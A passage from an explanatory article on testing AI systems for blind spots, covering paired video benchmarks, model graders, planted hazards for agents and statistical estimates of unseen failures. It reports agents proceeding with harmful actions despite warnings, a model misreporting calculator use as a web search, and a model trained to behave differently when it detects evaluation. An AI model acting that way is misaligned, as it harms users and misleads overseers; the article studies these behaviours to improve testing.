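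*Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) shows how an average score can hide a model's bias towards one answer. The models had to decide whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 60 percent overall, but they did far worse on backward clips than on forward ones. People scored roughly 80 to 100 percent in both directions.

Small departures from the chance level can be accidental. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) asked eight models which of six ways a camera was moving. People got 98 percent right and the models between 13.7 and 24.3 percent, while guessing gives 16.7 percent. The paper takes the scores below 16.7 percent as evidence that those models were biased away from the correct answer. But the reported percentages would all fit a test of 300 items, on which guessing alone produces anything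 from about 12 to 21 percent. If the test was that size, the lower scores show only that these models did no better than guessing. Likewise, a model that guesses at random on 100 pairs will usually pass between 17 and 33.

A developer can also check whether the items leak the answer by removing the feature and running the test again. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 a single frame from each video, then all the frames in random order, then the question alone. The share of items with four correct answers fell from 46.3 percent with the full video to 4.5, 3.0 and 1.5 percent, so the model had needed the order of events. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same three controls on its own paired test, where guessing passes 13.3 percent of pairs. A model trained with the paper's method passed 58.1 percent with the full video and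 1.1 percent with the question alone. Good pairs should produce a score this far below chance, because without the video the two questions in a pair are nearly identical and a consistent model gives both the same answer.

### Measuring people on the same input

If people fail an item too, it may be ambiguous or impossible, so the developer needs human scores on the same items. People can also work out the answer by comparing the two halves of a pair, so Li and colleagues split the four parts of each item among four people, each of whom saw only one video and one question at a time.

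People should also receive the same input as the system. In the main experiment, the models got one frame per second. With five frames per second, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 48.2 to 56.2 percent and GPT-5's from 46.3 to 51.0. Missing input had therefore caused some of their failures, and any diagnosis should check for it first. At ten frames per second, every model's score fell, so more frames alone would not have closed the gap. The paper lists 98.2 percent for people at all three rates, which looks like one measurement copied across. People probably can't judge how forcefully someone shakes a cup as well from one frame per second as from ten.

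### Video that shows nothing when paused

The objects in an ordinary video remain visible in every frame, so a model can often name them without following any movement. Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, removed this help. Their benchmark, SpookyBench, consists of 451 videos of black and white speckles, each hiding a word, the outline of an object or a moving scene. To hide a word, the researchers mark the pixels that its letters cover, then make the speckles inside the letters drift one way and those outside drift the other way. The brightness of pixel (x, y) at time t is

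- A(x, y + vt) inside the letters
- B(x, y − vt) outside them

where A and B are two patterns of random speckles and v is the speed. Every single frame is noise. A person watching the video groups the speckles that move together and reads the word, which vanishes when the video stops.

Six people identified 98 percent of the hidden contents, while every model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0. In June 2026 the project's web page, *SpookyBench* (2026), still listed 0 percent for every model, but the newest models on it dated from 2025. The results therefore show a gap in the 2025 models but do not show whether later models share it.

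The model has to name what it sees, so guessing almost never succeeds and any correct answer is convincing evidence of perception. However, a model that can detect movement but can't name what is moving scores 0, the same as a model that perceives nothing.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested several explanations for the zeros. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 400 of the videos, and both still scored 0 on the rest. They then used a standard algorithm to find where neighbouring speckles moved differently, and drew those boundaries onto the frames. Qwen2-VL's score rose from 0 to 51.5 percent and GPT-4o's to 59.1 percent, although both stayed below 4 percent on the moving scenes. So the models could recognise the shapes once the movement was drawn as lines. The researchers conclude that current designs have no mechanism for extracting the movement.

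Their experiment on frame rates complicates this conclusion. People identified 95.6 percent of a sample at 30 frames per second, 59.4 percent at 10, and nothing at 1. Four models scored 0 at every rate, so a shortage of frames does not explain their failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not one of the four, and Li and colleagues note that most models take in one frame per second by default. People cannot read the words at that rate either, so Gemini's score of 0 may reflect the software that selects the frames as much as the model. A system that can write and run code might also pass, since the algorithm that drew the boundaries is an ordinary program. The test remains just as useful to someone who deploys one of these systems as it stands, but the two possibilities would require different repairs.

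### A test built from collected failures

A developer with no particular feature in mind yet may prefer to start from failures that people have already noticed. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws its questions from a graduate AI course at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. In October 2025, each student had to propose five questions that people would find easy but leading chatbots got wrong. The researchers cut the resulting set from about 287 questions to 235 by removing duplicates, questions that models solved easily and questions that were too hard for people. Just under half of the remaining questions are purely text, about a fifth ask about an image, and the rest ask the model to generate one, such as a picture of a dog with five legs.

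For each question, the researchers wrote out the expected answer, the conditions it had to meet and the mistakes that models commonly made. They then tested 38 models. The language models answered each text or image question four times without tools. These are the results for two generations of models from OpenAI and Google:

| Model | Text questions, average | Text, right at least once in four tries | Image questions, average | Image, right at least once in four tries |
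|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 82.4% | 37.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 89.8% | 58.7% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 76.9% | 36.0% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 90.7% | 66.9% | 76.7% |

There are only 43 image questions, and each model's score on them has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the apparently large gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is uncertain. Results for particular skills are even less precise. On the 21 questions about counting objects in pictures, the best model got 57 percent and many got 30 to 40 percent. The best score for generating images was 54.8 percent, from Gemini 3 Pro Image. The results include no Claude models and none newer than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they do not show how the strongest current systems would do.

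Many of the text questions involve exact counting or spelling, which a short program can handle. Santelmo and colleagues therefore repeated the text questions with 11 models that could run Python code. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 9 points and GLM-5.1 gained almost 8, but GPT-5.4 lost 5. Models often wrote correct code but made a mistake when copying the input into it, for example by altering a string of letters. A tool can work around a gap only if it receives the input intact, so a developer who adds one has to run the test again to check whether it helped.

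Unlike the video tests, this one has no scores for people. The students and researchers judged the questions easy, but some of the published examples make that doubtful. One asks for the shortest route through a network of one-way links, and the correct answer has seven steps. Another asks for the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways. Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge that a human baseline would measure the gap more directly.

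### Why collected failures exaggerate

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a student who keeps only the questions it failed will keep some that it failed by chance. Suppose a model answers each question in some area correctly 80 percent of the time. A student asks 25 questions, sees about five failures and submits those questions, with a recorded failure rate of 100 percent. If someone asks the same model those five questions again, it will get about four right.

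Something like this may explain GPT-5's score. The model was already available when the students collected their questions, yet it answered 70.6 percent of the text questions correctly. Some students may instead have used a different chatbot or another setting. Either way, a single failure is weak evidence of a blind spot, because blind spots produce systematic errors. Repeated attempts are more informative. GPT-5 failed 17.6 percent of the text questions on all four tries, and those are the questions worth investigating.

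Choosing questions this way also distorts comparisons. A question picked because one model failed it counts against that model but does not test for the weaknesses of a rival that no student tried to fool. Santelmo and colleagues warn that their questions mainly target two models. Nevertheless, the best closed models beat the best open-weight ones by about 10 points, and open models also did worse than closed ones with similar scores on an index of established benchmarks. The researchers suggest that developers may have tuned open models to those benchmarks.

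The questions also do not show which gaps are most common. Spatial reasoning appears 53 times, more than any other skill, but that partly reflects what students expected a chatbot to get wrong. Gaps that no student thought of, or that people share with the chatbot, do not appear at all.

As with slices, the remedy is to use the collected failures only to find the feature, and then test it on new pairs that are kept whether or not any model fails them. *TimeBlind* kept or dropped each item according to whether its checkers approved it. A model's score on pairs chosen this way is a fair estimate of its performance on that kind of pair, but not in ordinary use, where the feature may rarely matter.

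### How tests age

Between the two generations in the table, OpenAI's score on image questions rose by 21 points and Google's by 31. Some of this is real improvement. Some may have occurred because the earlier failures were partly bad luck. Some may also come from training, because anyone can download the questions and reference answers, and Santelmo and colleagues expect that developers could train models to fit them. A model can learn that a particular picture contains 14 chess pieces without getting any better at counting.

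New items made in the same way can separate these explanations. If a model gets 85 percent on the old pairs and 65 percent on new ones of equal difficulty, about 20 points of its score came from familiarity with the old pairs. New items are easy to make for SpookyBench, whose software can generate any number of videos. Filming items or writing them by hand takes more work, so a developer may prefer to make extra ones at the start and keep some private.

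A test also becomes less precise as scores approach the top. GPT-5.5 scores 84 percent, so it fails about 17 of the roughly 108 text questions on an average try. Five faulty reference answers would hardly matter for a model that fails half the questions, but they could account for nearly a third of GPT-5.5's failures.

### The grader as a second system with blind spots

A program can grade answers when there are two fixed options. For open answers and generated images, developers increasingly use another model as the grader, and that model may miss the feature the test is about.

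Santelmo and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the grader and let it run code. To validate it, they judged more than 100 responses by hand, about half of which the grader had marked correct. The grader matched the human judgements on 96.6 percent of written answers and 90.9 percent of images. They also found no substantial evidence that it favoured Google's models. If anything, it accepted wrong answers from other companies' models more often.

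These error rates pull scores towards the middle. If the grader is right with probability a on both good and bad answers, a model whose true score is p receives

a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p).

If the automated scorer judges both correct and incorrect images accurately 90.9 percent of the time, a perfect image generator would score 91 percent and one that succeeds 10 percent of the time would score 17 percent. The scorer's errors have little effect on scores near 50 percent, including those of the best image generators in the test, which score just above 50.

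A more serious problem is that a grader's mistakes may all concern one feature. Suppose it agrees with people on 96 of 100 answers, and five of the 100 contain counting errors. Its four mistakes could all be among those five, so it would miss most counting errors while appearing very reliable. The grader in *Blind-Spots-Bench* can compare written answers with a reference solution without looking at the picture, but for generated images it has to check the dog's legs itself. Gemini 3 Flash answered only 64.5 percent of the benchmark's image questions correctly, and counting was among the hardest skills for every model. Running code may help it, but agreement with people on images in general does not show that it can count legs.

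The paired design works for graders as well. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, planted errors in good answers and checked whether a grader noticed. For example, they changed "a dalmatian sitting on the grass" to "a labrador", or edited a picture so that its shadows pointed towards the light. Human annotators confirmed which changes deserved a lower score. The researchers built more than 4,000 items and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B as graders. These are the shares of planted errors that the four graders missed:

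| Method | Written answers about images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Score one answer by itself | 32–44% | 46–55% |
| Score one answer on listed criteria | 25–33% | 33–47% |
| Score one answer against a correct one | 15–22% | 22–30% |
| Choose the better of two answers | 13–23% | 32–36% |
| Choose the better of two on listed criteria | 12–16% | 18–26% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a miss means an unchanged score in the first two, a perfect score in the third, and a failure to choose the correct answer in the others. Still, graders clearly did better when they had something to compare. More reasoning did not reliably help, and graders sometimes described the error in their explanations without lowering the score. Khan and colleagues used Gemini models to produce the correct answers and pictures, which may have given Gemini an advantage as a grader.

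They also included changes that should not affect the score, such as a paraphrase, and the results for these make the graders look worse. When the graders scored one written answer at a time, one of them left the score unchanged for 44.1 percent of real errors and 47.8 percent of harmless changes. Its score moved almost as often for a harmless change as for an error, so many of the score changes counted as noticing an error may be noise. Graders that chose between two answers missed fewer errors, but they treated a harmless change as a tie in only 13 to 18 percent of cases. A developer who tests a grader therefore needs both kinds of change, just as a test of the driving agent needs the plain white vehicle as well as the ambulance.

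Judging an agent's work is harder, because the evidence is spread over a long record of commands and their results. In *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), models judged 32 attempts at each computer task and picked the one most likely to have succeeded. On one task, only one attempt had worked. Qwen3.5-9B, the small model that made the attempts, rated 31 of them a success, while the larger GLM-5.2 picked the right one. Across 100 tasks, a random pick succeeded 42 percent of the time, Qwen's pick 54 percent and GLM-5.2's pick 65 percent. A perfect judge would have reached 85 percent. The judges could only read the records, and running checks on the finished work might have improved their choices.

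Using several graders helps only if they miss different things. If three graders each miss 20 percent of errors independently, all three miss the same error 0.8 percent of the time. If they have the same blind spot, that rises to 20 percent, and their agreement makes the wrong verdict look more certain. The study of visual puzzles described earlier, in which most failing models failed for the same reason, suggests that it is risky to assume independence. A developer can measure the overlap by planting errors that depend on the feature and counting how many all the graders miss. If the count is too high, people or a purpose-built program have to grade that part of the test.

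### Planting a hazard for an agent

An agent can cause harm by failing to check for a hazard. To test for this, a developer plants one that the agent will see only if it looks. Suppose the task is to delete an old folder, and a note in a neighbouring file says that a colleague still needs it. The instructions do not mention the note, but a careful person would probably check before deleting the folder.

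An agent that deletes the folder may have missed the note, or may have read it and gone ahead. An agent that leaves the folder alone may have been careful, or may simply have failed to work out how to delete it. Three versions of the same task separate these possibilities:

| Version | What the agent should do | What failure indicates |
|---|---|---|
| There is no hazard | Delete the folder | It cannot do the task, or is too cautious |
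| The instructions mention the hazard | Leave the folder and report the problem | It does not avoid a harm it knows about |
| The note mentions the hazard | Read the note, then leave the folder and report the problem | It did not look, or looked and went ahead |

The version without a hazard helps distinguish safe agents from incapable ones. *Just Do It!?* tested nine leading models on 90 computer tasks that a sensible agent would question or refuse, and found that they often carried on regardless. Smaller models appeared safer only because they were less able to carry out the harmful action. Prompts that told the agents to consider the context or reflect on their actions had a limited effect. An agent that carries on after a clear warning won't become safe by reading more files, so it is important to measure whether agents avoid the hazard as well as whether they look for it.

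In the version with the note, the developer records whether the agent opened the file and whether it deleted the folder. If L is the share of runs in which the agent looks, h₁ the rate of harm when it has looked and h₀ the rate when it has not, the total rate of harm is

H = L × h₁ + (1 − L) × h₀.

In the SEAM study from the first section, where the warning was in an email, the DeepSeek model's total harm rate was 0.48 × 0.14 + 0.52 × 0.88, or about 52 percent. If the model had avoided harm every time it opened the email, but opened it no more often, the total would have fallen only to 46 percent. If it had opened the email every time and otherwise behaved as before, the total would have fallen to 14 percent, provided that reading the email was what made it careful. Almost all of the possible improvement therefore lay in getting the model to open the email, which a single harm score would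 not have shown.

The developer should check the record of the agent's actions to see whether it looked, and use a program to inspect the folder afterwards, because the agent's own report may be wrong. Opening a file does not prove that the agent took in the warning, but the version of the test that states the hazard in the instructions gives some idea of how the agent behaves when the warning is hard to miss. The developer should also count how many irrelevant files the agent opens, because few people would want to use an agent that finds the note by reading everything on the computer before each action.

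Planted hazards, like other test items, become less informative over time. If the warning is always in a neighbouring file, training can teach the agent to check only neighbouring files. Moving the warning to an email, a calendar or the folder's own history shows whether the agent has learned to look for reasons not to act or has only learned where to find them in this test.

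## Estimating what the search has missed

Searches and tests give a developer a list of known blind spots. Before releasing the system, the developer needs some idea of how much that list leaves out. Several statistical methods estimate this from the failures a search found, or from the fact that it found none. They all assume that the unseen failures resemble the seen ones in some way, and their estimates are wrong when they don't.

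### A run without failures

Suppose a system completes 3,000 independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5 percent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%.

A system that fails more often than once in 1,000 trials would therefore have less than a 5 percent chance of getting through all 3,000. In that sense, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. For n trials the bound is about 3/n. (The earlier estimate that it takes 3,000 labelled white vehicles to find an ambulance among them comes from the same calculation.)

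This is a weak guarantee for a widely used system. At ten million uses a day, a failure rate just under 0.1 percent means almost 10,000 failures a day.

The trials also have to be independent. If a car drives 100 routes 30 times each and behaves the same way every time it repeats a route, it has completed 100 trials rather than 3,000, and the bound rises to about 3 percent. And the trials have to come from the situations the system will meet in use, so no number of trials in a simulator without ambulances provides evidence about how the car responds to them.

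Finally, the estimate depends on whether the oracle detects failures when they happen. If it detects only half of them, 3,000 trials without a reported failure put the true rate below 0.2 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The bound does not cover any kind of failure that the oracle can't detect.

A clean result from a language model can also be misleading, because the model may answer a request safely once and harmfully another time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

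### Whether the next failure will be of a new type

A developer who logs failures can estimate the chance that the next one will be of a type not yet in the log. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on wartime codebreaking. If N is the number of failures in the log and N₁ is the number of types that appear only once, then

P(next failure is of a new type) ≈ N₁ ÷ N.

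If 12 of 1,000 logged failures are the only ones of their type, the estimate is 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2 percent. To see why, we can remove each failure from the log in turn and check whether the other 999 include its type. For 12 of the failures they don't, so each of these would have been a new type to someone who had seen only the other 999.

The 1.2 percent is a share of failures, so if the system fails in 2 percent of uses, a new type of failure will turn up in about 0.024 percent of uses, or one in 4,200. The estimate does not measure how many types are missing or how harmful they are. One missing type could account for the whole 1.2 percent of failures, or a thousand could account for 0.0012 percent each.

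The Good-Turing estimate requires the log to be a random sample of the failures that occur in use, and a directed search does not produce one. A search that keeps returning to earlier failures will find many examples of the same types, so few types appear only once and the estimate comes out too low. Even a random sample goes out of date when the product gets new users or functions.

The estimate also depends on how people sort the failures. One person might log signs misread in rain and signs misread in fog as two types, while another counts them as one. If nobody recognises a type of failure, it never enters the log, so the estimate can approach zero while that failure continues.

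### Comparing the findings of two teams

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer can apply the same method, called capture-recapture, to blind spots by having two teams search separately. If they find n₁ and n₂ blind spots, with m in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

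Suppose the teams find 30 and 24 blind spots, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 percent. If it found 40 percent of all blind spots, the total is 24 / 0.4 = 60. Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42, so 18 would remain unfound.

The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a blind spot the first team found than any other, but some blind spots are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 100 blind spots, 40 easy to find and 60 hard, and each team finds 70 percent of the easy ones and 5 percent of the hard ones. Each team then finds about 31, with about 20 in common, and the estimated total is about 49. Together the teams have found about 42, so they would believe that about 7 remain when the true number is about 58.

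In the extreme case, neither team can perceive some feature at all. Adding 40 blind spots that depend on it would leave the teams' counts of 30 and 24 and their overlap of 12 unchanged, so the estimate would still be 60 when the truth was 100. This is more likely when both teams rely on AI models, since models often fail for the same reasons. Teams that use different sensors or come from different professions should overlap less in what they miss. If the teams divide the work between them, they find few of the same blind spots, and the estimate is too high.

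The teams also have to decide whether two descriptions, such as "dogs in snow" and "white dogs", refer to the same blind spot. If they overlook three of their 12 matches, the estimated total rises from 60 to 80. Even when every assumption holds, the numbers are so small that chance gives the estimate of 60 a 95 percent range of roughly 42 to 75. The developer could instead measure a search's success rate on planted blind spots, as Plumb and colleagues did, but natural ones may be harder to find.

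### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

The zero-failure bound treats every successful trial alike, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict the worst behaviour in a large deployment from a much smaller test.

For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This can be one in a million for a query that has never produced the behaviour. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

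log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed, and therefore a forecast of the highest score among n queries in deployment.

The line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻², or 1 percent, for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹, or 10 percent, for 100,000. Testers could therefore forecast a query that fails one time in ten even if their 1,000 test queries produced no failures.

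Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. In the main experiment, another model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

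Most of these forecasts were of the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword. There the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

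The deployments in these experiments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests and drew queries from the same source. A real deployment may involve billions of queries, and users may change what they ask. The method also needs a score for a particular behaviour, so it can forecast how bad a known type of failure will get but cannot reveal a type that nobody has thought to score.

### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

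*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examined where the errors in these forecasts come from. Part of the error is chance, which tends to make the forecast too high when there are ten points on the line. Another part arises because the highest scores may follow a curve instead of a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The rest, which matters most for blind spots, arises when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test lacks, and it makes the forecast too low.

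Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model misbehave. A test of a million prompts has only a 1 percent chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will include about 100. If the model's scores on ordinary prompts are unrelated to its scores on these, extrapolating from the ordinary scores can't help. Similarly, a car's near misses with ordinary white vehicles are poor evidence of what it will do near an ambulance.

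Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

To fix this, they train the model until its worst failures match the forecast. They repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and penalise the model for the difference between the forecast and the outcome. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. However, the training set has to include the rare inputs, and the researchers tested the trained models only on kinds of input used in training. The method therefore helps with rare failures the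 developer already knows about, but there is no evidence that it makes undiscovered ones more predictable.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid some of this extrapolation by testing on a large sample of real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply from each and has the new model write a replacement. Automated checks then count the unwanted behaviours in the new replies.

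Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded predictions for 20 such behaviours and compared them with the rates it later observed. Across this release and several earlier ones, for which it made the predictions retrospectively, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. Much of the error came from imperfect reconstruction of the tools and other conditions in the original conversations, which OpenAI expects to improve.

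The method can also reveal new types of failure. OpenAI reports that the method would have exposed "calculator hacking", in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a web search. This was the only new type of misalignment OpenAI found in the traffic it studied. That is encouraging, but if OpenAI's checks could not recognise a type of misalignment, it would have been absent from both the simulation and the later count, and their results would still have agreed.

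OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Researchers can estimate smaller probabilities by making failures more common and then correcting for the increase. Angell and colleagues sample answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, and reduce the weight of each answer according to how much more likely the alteration made it. The method let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but it requires access to the model's internals.

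The result also depends heavily on the wording of the query. For one harmful request, the estimated probability that Qwen2.5-7B would comply was 0.02 percent with the original wording and 45 percent with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when users phrase the request differently.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare behaviour using only a model's answers. The method generates prompts from a precisely defined random process and approaches the behaviour in stages, such as increasingly long answers. If a tenth of prompts reach the first stage, a tenth of those reach the second, a tenth of those reach the third and three tenths of those reach the last, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03 percent. The researchers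 warn that such figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The estimates changed substantially when they changed the process that generated the prompts.

### How a road-vehicle standard treats unknown hazards

Carmakers have to decide what to do about hazards they have not found. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning harm that occurs although no component has broken. A camera that works as designed but cannot distinguish an ambulance from a van is an example. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

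| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | A plain white van that the car passes safely | An unusual vehicle that nobody considered, but the car handles well |
| **Hazardous** | An ambulance, once a test has exposed the blind spot | An ambulance, before anyone has thought of it |

"Unknown" here describes the developer's knowledge, whereas an unknown unknown is an input on which the model is confidently wrong. Once a test exposes the ambulance problem, the developer knows about the scenario, but the car will still drive past ambulances with full confidence until someone fixes it.

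For known hazardous scenarios, the developer tests each one and shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody can do this for unknown scenarios, so the standard requires evidence about the overall risk, but not proof that no unknown hazards remain. The developer first sets and justifies a criterion for acceptable risk, then derives a validation target, such as a number of hours or kilometres of driving. Suitable evidence can come from long drives on public roads, randomised simulations, and tests of unusual combinations of conditions. After release, the developer must keep monitoring vehicles for hazards that the tests missed.

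Under the zero-failure bound, a developer needs about three million hours without hazardous behaviour to show with 95 percent confidence that it occurs less than once per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take 125 days. If an update then changes how the cars drive, the developer has to justify counting the earlier hours. Simulation is faster, but simulated hours count as evidence only for hazards that the simulator can produce.

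### Passing the tests for the wrong reason

A system can also pass every test for a reason that will not hold in use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this argument. Suppose two explanations of a system's behaviour predict the same actions in every tested situation but different actions elsewhere. Any set of test results is then as likely under one explanation as under the other, so no result can favour either.

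In his example, an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half of the bridges in deployment have them. An agent could pass every test whether it avoids lava under all conditions, relies on the guardrails to find its way, or takes a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails.

Increasing the number of test layouts from 1,000 to a million would lower the zero-failure bound from 0.3 percent to 0.0003 percent. Yet the agent that needs guardrails could still fail on half of the bridges in deployment. More tests of the same kind cannot reveal this problem, but testing the agent on a few bridges without guardrails would. Even then, the agent might be relying on something else that all the tests share, such as the colour of the lava.

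The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, which include two explanations that agree on every test. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result and does not claim that testing is useless. He also trained a small language model to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. The experiment shows that such a system can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

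After a blind spot is repaired, testers need to vary whatever the earlier tests had in common. A car that now pulls over for ambulances may have learned to recognise their markings, or only the flashing lights that were on in every test. Internal evidence, such as a probe for the markings, can help distinguish these explanations, but a successful probe would not prove that the car uses the markings.

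Making tests resemble real use also helps. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment:

V ≤ √(2I),

where V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any action, and I measures how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is being tested. If they reveal nothing, I is 0 and the system must behave the same way in both. Even a small I of 0.02, when the maximum is about 0.69, allows a difference of up to 20 percentage points.

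GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and almost 100 percent of traditional evaluations. The similar rates for replayed and real conversations seem like a good sign, but they do not prove that I is zero, because the model might respond to differences it does not report.

But the limit applies to what the system does, not to the harm it causes. A car that cannot tell an ambulance from a white van can behave exactly as it did on test roads without ambulances and still block ambulances on real roads.

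## What a penalty teaches a system that cannot see its cause

When a test exposes a blind spot, the obvious remedy is to penalise the harm and keep training. Whether the system learns the intended lesson depends on which situations it can tell apart when it acts. A small example lets us calculate the outcome.

Suppose that one in every hundred big white vehicles on the driving agent's route is an ambulance and the rest are vans. Driving on fast earns the agent 10 points, and slowing down earns 2. If it drives on fast past an ambulance, it also loses a penalty of P points. The ambulances and vans look identical to the agent, so it has to treat them alike. Its average score per vehicle is

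- 10 − 0.01P if it is always fast
- 2 if it is always slow.

Always driving fast is better when P is below 800, and always driving slowly is better when P is above 800. At exactly 800 the agent might alternate, but it would slow down as often for vans as for ambulances. No value of P makes it slow down only for ambulances.

If a developer sets the penalty at 500, the agent's behaviour will not change. Raising it to 1,000 will eliminate the harm, which looks like success if the evaluation counts only harm. But the agent will now slow down for 99 plain vans to protect one ambulance. A test that includes plain vans, like the paired tests described earlier, would reveal the unnecessary slowing.

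The calculation also assumes that the agent has practised enough to learn the averages. A short run of vehicles may well include no ambulance, in which case the agent will not have experienced the penalty.

### The value of a cue and of a check

Now suppose that the agent can also see flashing lights. They are on in 90 percent of the ambulances, but also on 10 percent of the vans, such as those doing roadworks. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a vehicle with flashing lights is an ambulance is

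(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 1/12.

For a vehicle without flashing lights, the probability of an ambulance is 0.001 ÷ 0.892, or 1 in 892. The agent loses 8 points by slowing down, so it should slow down only when the probability of an ambulance multiplied by the penalty, P, is more than 8. That requires P to exceed 8 × 12 = 96 for a vehicle with lights and 8 × 892 = 7,136 for one without. Any penalty between those two values makes the agent slow down for flashing lights and drive on otherwise.

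The agent will still drive fast past the 10% of ambulances that have their lights off. Raising the penalty within this range does not help, and raising it above 7,136 makes the agent slow down for everything again.

Instead of the lights, the developer could give the agent a check that costs 0.5 points and always reveals whether the vehicle is an ambulance, such as a radio query. An agent that checks every vehicle and slows down only for ambulances earns

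0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 2 − 0.5 = 9.42.

This is always better than driving slowly, and it beats driving fast when P exceeds 58. These are the best average scores the agent can achieve at three different penalties:

| What the agent has | P = 50 | P = 500 | P = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 9.5 (always fast) | 5.0 (always fast) | 2.0 (always slow) |
| Flashing lights | 9.5 (always fast) | 8.6 (slow for lights) | 4.1 (slow for lights) |
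| A check | 9.5 (always fast) | 9.4 (checks every vehicle) | 9.4 (checks every vehicle) |

If the agent has both the lights and the check, it can save effort by checking only some vehicles. When the probability of an ambulance is q, checking beats driving fast if the penalty P is above 8 + 0.5/q. This threshold is 14 for vehicles with flashing lights and 454 for those without, so at a penalty of 200 the agent would check only the vehicles with flashing lights.

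A penalty therefore works through information the system has or can obtain. If the input contains a useful feature that the system ignores, as with the white dog's whiskers, a penalty pushes training towards using it. If the system could look but often doesn't, like the computer-use agent that left the warning email unopened, a penalty can train it to look more often. If the information is out of reach, the developer has to supply a sensor or a check before any penalty can teach the system to be cautious only when caution is warranted.

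### Charging a language model for wrong answers

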